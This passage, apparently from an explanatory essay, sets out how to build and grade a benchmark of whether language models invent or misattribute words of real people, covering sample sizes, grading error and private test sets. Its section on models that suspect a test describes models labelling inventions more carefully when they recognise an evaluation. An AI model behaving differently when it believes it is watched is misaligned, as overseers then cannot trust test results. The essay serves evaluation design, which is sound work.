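With *n* = 400, the margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, at 1.96 × 0.025, or 4.9 percentage points. If a model invents words without a label in 10 per cent of responses, the margin is about 3 points. The full test would need 9,600 prompts but only 3,200 openings, because each opening appears in three requests.

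When two cells use different openings, a larger gap is needed to show a real difference between them, because both results are uncertain. If both rates are near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points. Comparing a plain request with a fictional one is usually more precise because both use the same openings.

Four hundred items are too few to rule out rare failures. If a model never writes a fake withdrawal statement in 400 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 statements per million requests.

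The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same person. If a cell has ten openings from each of 40 politicians, and a model's results for the same politician have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error grows from 4.9 to about 6.8 points. Using one opening per person avoids this. Sending the same opening several times shows how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing new openings.

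It may be impossible to find 400 well-documented popular misquotations of living people. A cell with 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is still small enough to distinguish a model that usually corrects misquotations from one that rarely does.

### Grading the answers

A continuation that matches no record may still be what the person said or wrote, so testers should take authentic openings only from speeches and letters whose full text survives. Editors of parliamentary reports remove repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, so the official text can differ from the spoken words. If a recording exists, the test should accept either version.

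Tests should also score misattribution and fabrication separately, because they need different corrections. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, distinguishes between citing the wrong existing article, inventing an article number and agreeing with a false premise. For attributed text, the equivalents would be giving real words to the wrong speaker, inventing words and accepting a false opening.

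Testers also have to decide whether each response contains a label. Berman and colleagues could use simple software to find authors' names, and a second model agreed with 99 per cent of a sample of the software's decisions. Labels are harder to detect because they take many forms, from a note at the top to a joke that reveals the text is invented. Suppose a model leaves 2 per cent of its inventions unlabelled and the grading software misses 5 per cent of the labels on the rest. The measured rate of unlabelled inventions would be about 7 per cent, and testing more items wouldn't correct it. People should grade a sample from every cell to estimate this error.

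Testers should run each model with and without web search, and both through the API and in the developer's app, because a system prompt may apply only in the app. They also need to record the date and the exact versions of the model and the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed some of its evaluation figures for GPT-6 Astra after launch. Part of the test should stay private so that developers can't train on it. Most of the models' answers should stay private too, because they would include thousands of invented statements under living people's names.

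### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave more carefully if it recognises a test. A prompt containing only an opening and "Continue this text" looks like a test, especially if the named person never wrote the opening. A model that has learned to expect trick questions might label the text it invents in response to that prompt, but not when a student casually asks how a speech continues.

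The instructions can also reveal that the model is being tested. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* gave every model an explicit option to say it was unsure, so that invented articles couldn't be blamed on a forced choice. GPT-OSS-120B still fabricated 24 per cent of the time. The option is fair, but students don't normally offer it, so the main test should leave it out. A smaller run that includes it would show how many fabrications the option prevents.

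Testers can make the requests more realistic by putting them in longer conversations about homework or a speechwriting job, with the spelling mistakes and missing details of real messages. They can compare the results with those from bare versions of the same requests. If a model labels 95 per cent of its inventions in the bare version and 70 per cent in the realistic one, the lower figure is probably closer to what users get. Where a model's reasoning is visible, testers can also count how often it mentions being tested, although a model may treat a request as a test without mentioning it.

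Developers could also check samples of real conversations and report only the rates. These conversations give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But nobody has recorded which users wanted the person's real words and which wanted new ones, so the checker would have to infer this from the same few lines the model had.
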